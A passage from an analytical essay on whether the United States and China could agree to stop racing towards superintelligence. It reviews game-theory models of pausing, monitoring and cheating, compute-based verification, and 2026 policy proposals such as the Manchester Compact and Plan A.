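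This is a good objection to stopping alone, but a weaker one to an agreement that also binds China. Self-improving AI is also a reason against racing as well as for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that developers would be more likely to lose control of AI that improved so quickly, and that a country that had lost control of its AI would not be able to use it to dominate others.

### How bad would losing control have to be?

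Roussel and colleagues calculate when it is in a state's interest to pause. Two states compete to build superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Pausing here means putting safety first, so a state that pauses can still win, but it is slower. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control, which harms both. The best choice depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap between the leader and the follower;
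- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner;
- the cost of losing control, C, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning.

If the two states are equally capable, neither gains by racing against a rival that pauses as long as

C > W × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) / 0.3 − 1

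With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold for C is about 1.6. If its rival pauses, a state can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing. When C is 1, racing raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.57, so it races. When C is 2, racing lowers the payoff to 0.45, so it would rather pause. If its rival races, the state does better by racing too, unless C is above about 8.9.

The formulas in the paper give the following results for equal states and for a leader that is 0.2 ahead on the model's scale of capability:

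| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal states | One state is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call the four situations Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the follower races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). In their example of Subversion, the leader can be careful and still win 62 percent of the time, while the follower's best chance is to cut corners. The risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

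A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If the prize W is 0.7 instead of 1, the threshold for equal states falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect. Luck plays a similar role in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

Much of the dispute about racing concerns the value of C. If a government thinks losing a winner-takes-all race is as bad as extinction, C is 0 and two equal states race. Roussel and colleagues argue that C could be well above 1, because extinction would be a far greater loss than any strategic gain. Their argument is hard to deny from humanity's point of view, but the model depends on what governments believe.

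The 15 percent is less well supported. The paper bases it on surveys of AI researchers, who were asked about AI in general and not about how much danger a pause would remove. If racing added only 5 percentage points of risk, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to 2.9. The model also ends when one state succeeds, so it leaves out any danger from the loser later finishing its own AI.

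Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because concern about losing control has grown since 2023. They point to open letters, the Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, new government safety institutes, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But none of these made anyone slow down, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

A worse catastrophe gives a country more reason to stop racing only if stopping makes the catastrophe less likely. In this model, stopping does. The 15 percent risk disappears if both states pause, and if only one of two equal states pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely. In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision because each country expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI if it holds back. RAND's model contains both results. The expected harm counts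 against accelerating if the rival keeps to the normal pace, but cancels out if the rival accelerates, since both countries then suffer it anyway.

### Catching a cheat in time

Even if two countries would both rather stop, each needs a way to know that the other has stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies a planned 36-month pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable, including through adoption, but continue safety research. Either could secretly start again.

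In the example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival finds out too late. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery, p, satisfies

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

which gives a p of about 32 percent. Monitoring has to provide that chance before the cheat catches up, and the time available shrinks. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later can progress faster. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of honest restraint, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The gap in capability hasn't changed at all.

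Faster detection costs more, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race. In the example, that budget buys a 32 percent chance of discovery within 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the agreement isn't worth the monitoring it needs. Other assumptions change the date:

| Change to the example | Cooperation holds until month |
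|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never holds |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more by keeping to it. With cheaper monitoring, from month 31.8 the remaining pause is too short for a country that cheats to catch up before the planned restart.

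These dates are only illustrative because Gan chose the values for survival and strategic control without evidence. If the example instead uses the risks from Gan's main scenario, in which a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, restarting would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat, so its threat to restart isn't believable. After about six months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat believable. A higher risk of catastrophe can therefore make an agreement both more attractive and harder to enforce.

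A country that cheats despite a 32 percent chance of discovery has a 68 percent chance of success. The risk of discovery may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but not a reckless one. Raising the chance of discovery to 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which is more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

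### What inspectors would have to watch

Inspectors could monitor AI training more easily than AI use. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Governments could therefore move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the few factories that make them, and ban training above a certain amount of compute. People could keep using existing models that aren't catastrophically dangerous, so a country could limit development and still adopt AI quickly.

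Katzke and Futerman also favour limits on development. They think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary uses of AI, so inspectors could check for one without learning many military secrets. They expect a treaty on AI in general to fail because civilian and military uses are much harder to tell apart. An agreement that limited only development would do little to reduce the dangers of automated weapons and command systems.

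Governments may also lose the ability to enforce such limits. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, an equally capable one might take about 11,000 in two years at the slower rate, or 28 at the faster rate. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and restrict some research. Limits on training would also not affect a dangerous model that someone had already published.

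Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt advanced AI development, includes society's growing dependence on AI among the obstacles to restraint. Fast adoption could therefore make a later agreement harder to reach, even if the AI in use is safe. A government whose hospitals and ministries rely on ever better models would be reluctant to accept a limit on them.

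Governments may also hesitate to join an agreement without knowing how it would end. Finke looked at treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period, while a new organisation works out the conditions for safe development. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

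Another approach relies on threats instead of inspections. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage, hack or, as a last resort, bomb any project that tries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these threats could delay superintelligence but doubt that they would work for long, because better algorithms would eventually let countries build it without large data centres. If developers learned to stop hackers and saboteurs, states would have only missiles left, and a government might fire them because it misjudged what a data centre was doing.

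### Giving the follower a reason to stop

A leader could offer the follower something in return for stopping, but money doesn't work well. If the leader pays everything at once, the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up, and the follower knows this from the start.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, suggest that the leader share knowledge with the follower instead. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it passes on an older one, so the gap stays the same. In return, the follower gives up its own pursuit of the most powerful AI. If the leader stops sharing, the follower is still close enough to resume the race, so both have a reason to keep the bargain. The follower also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. The idea comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty,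 under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and in return get help with civilian nuclear power.

The bargain may work only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size. In one example, it works when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather try to win, and if the follower is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When ordinary AI brings only small benefits, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without any deal. When those benefits are very large compared with the harm from accidents, the bargain fails whatever the gap. The rapid spread of useful AI could therefore make a deal harder to reach, although it also gives the leader more to offer.

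Stafford and Trager find that the bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. But the follower has to accept that the leader will build the most powerful AI first. China would probably want more than shared technology in return, such as a say in how the United States used that AI. Shared knowledge might also help the follower race later, much as civilian nuclear assistance, some critics worry, has helped countries build weapons.

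### Current proposals

The proposals of 2026 differ in whom they would bind and whether they would slow anyone down:

| Proposal | Who would take part | Limit on capability or speed | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six AI and chip companies | None | Safety audits |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | AI laboratories | Yes, on how far AI may exceed human ability | Evidence of adequate safeguards before each new level |
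| Manchester Compact | Governments | None announced | Independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Yes, including a pause from 2035 to 2040 | Chip counts, audits of data centres and open research |

The White House Accord has the advantage that companies have already accepted it, but it does little about the incentive to race.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits that rise over time, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would be close to a common rule if every leading laboratory joined, but it would also need a reliable measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities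 for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. It would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions. An agreement among American companies alone would not remove their government's fear of China.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The G20 includes the United States, China and several countries that share the risk but build none of the leading models. The compact's emphasis on human oversight also makes it more relevant to adoption than the other proposals. But a promise to keep people in control is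 hard to check, especially in armed forces, and companies could keep their staff in control of AI and still race each other.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, comes closest to what the models suggest is necessary. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each would declare its compute, and training would take place only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

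The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring, slower growth in compute or larger gains from cooperation. The starting date may be a bigger problem, because if an 18-month race like the one in the AI Futures Project's own example began in early 2027, it would end before the agreement was due to start.
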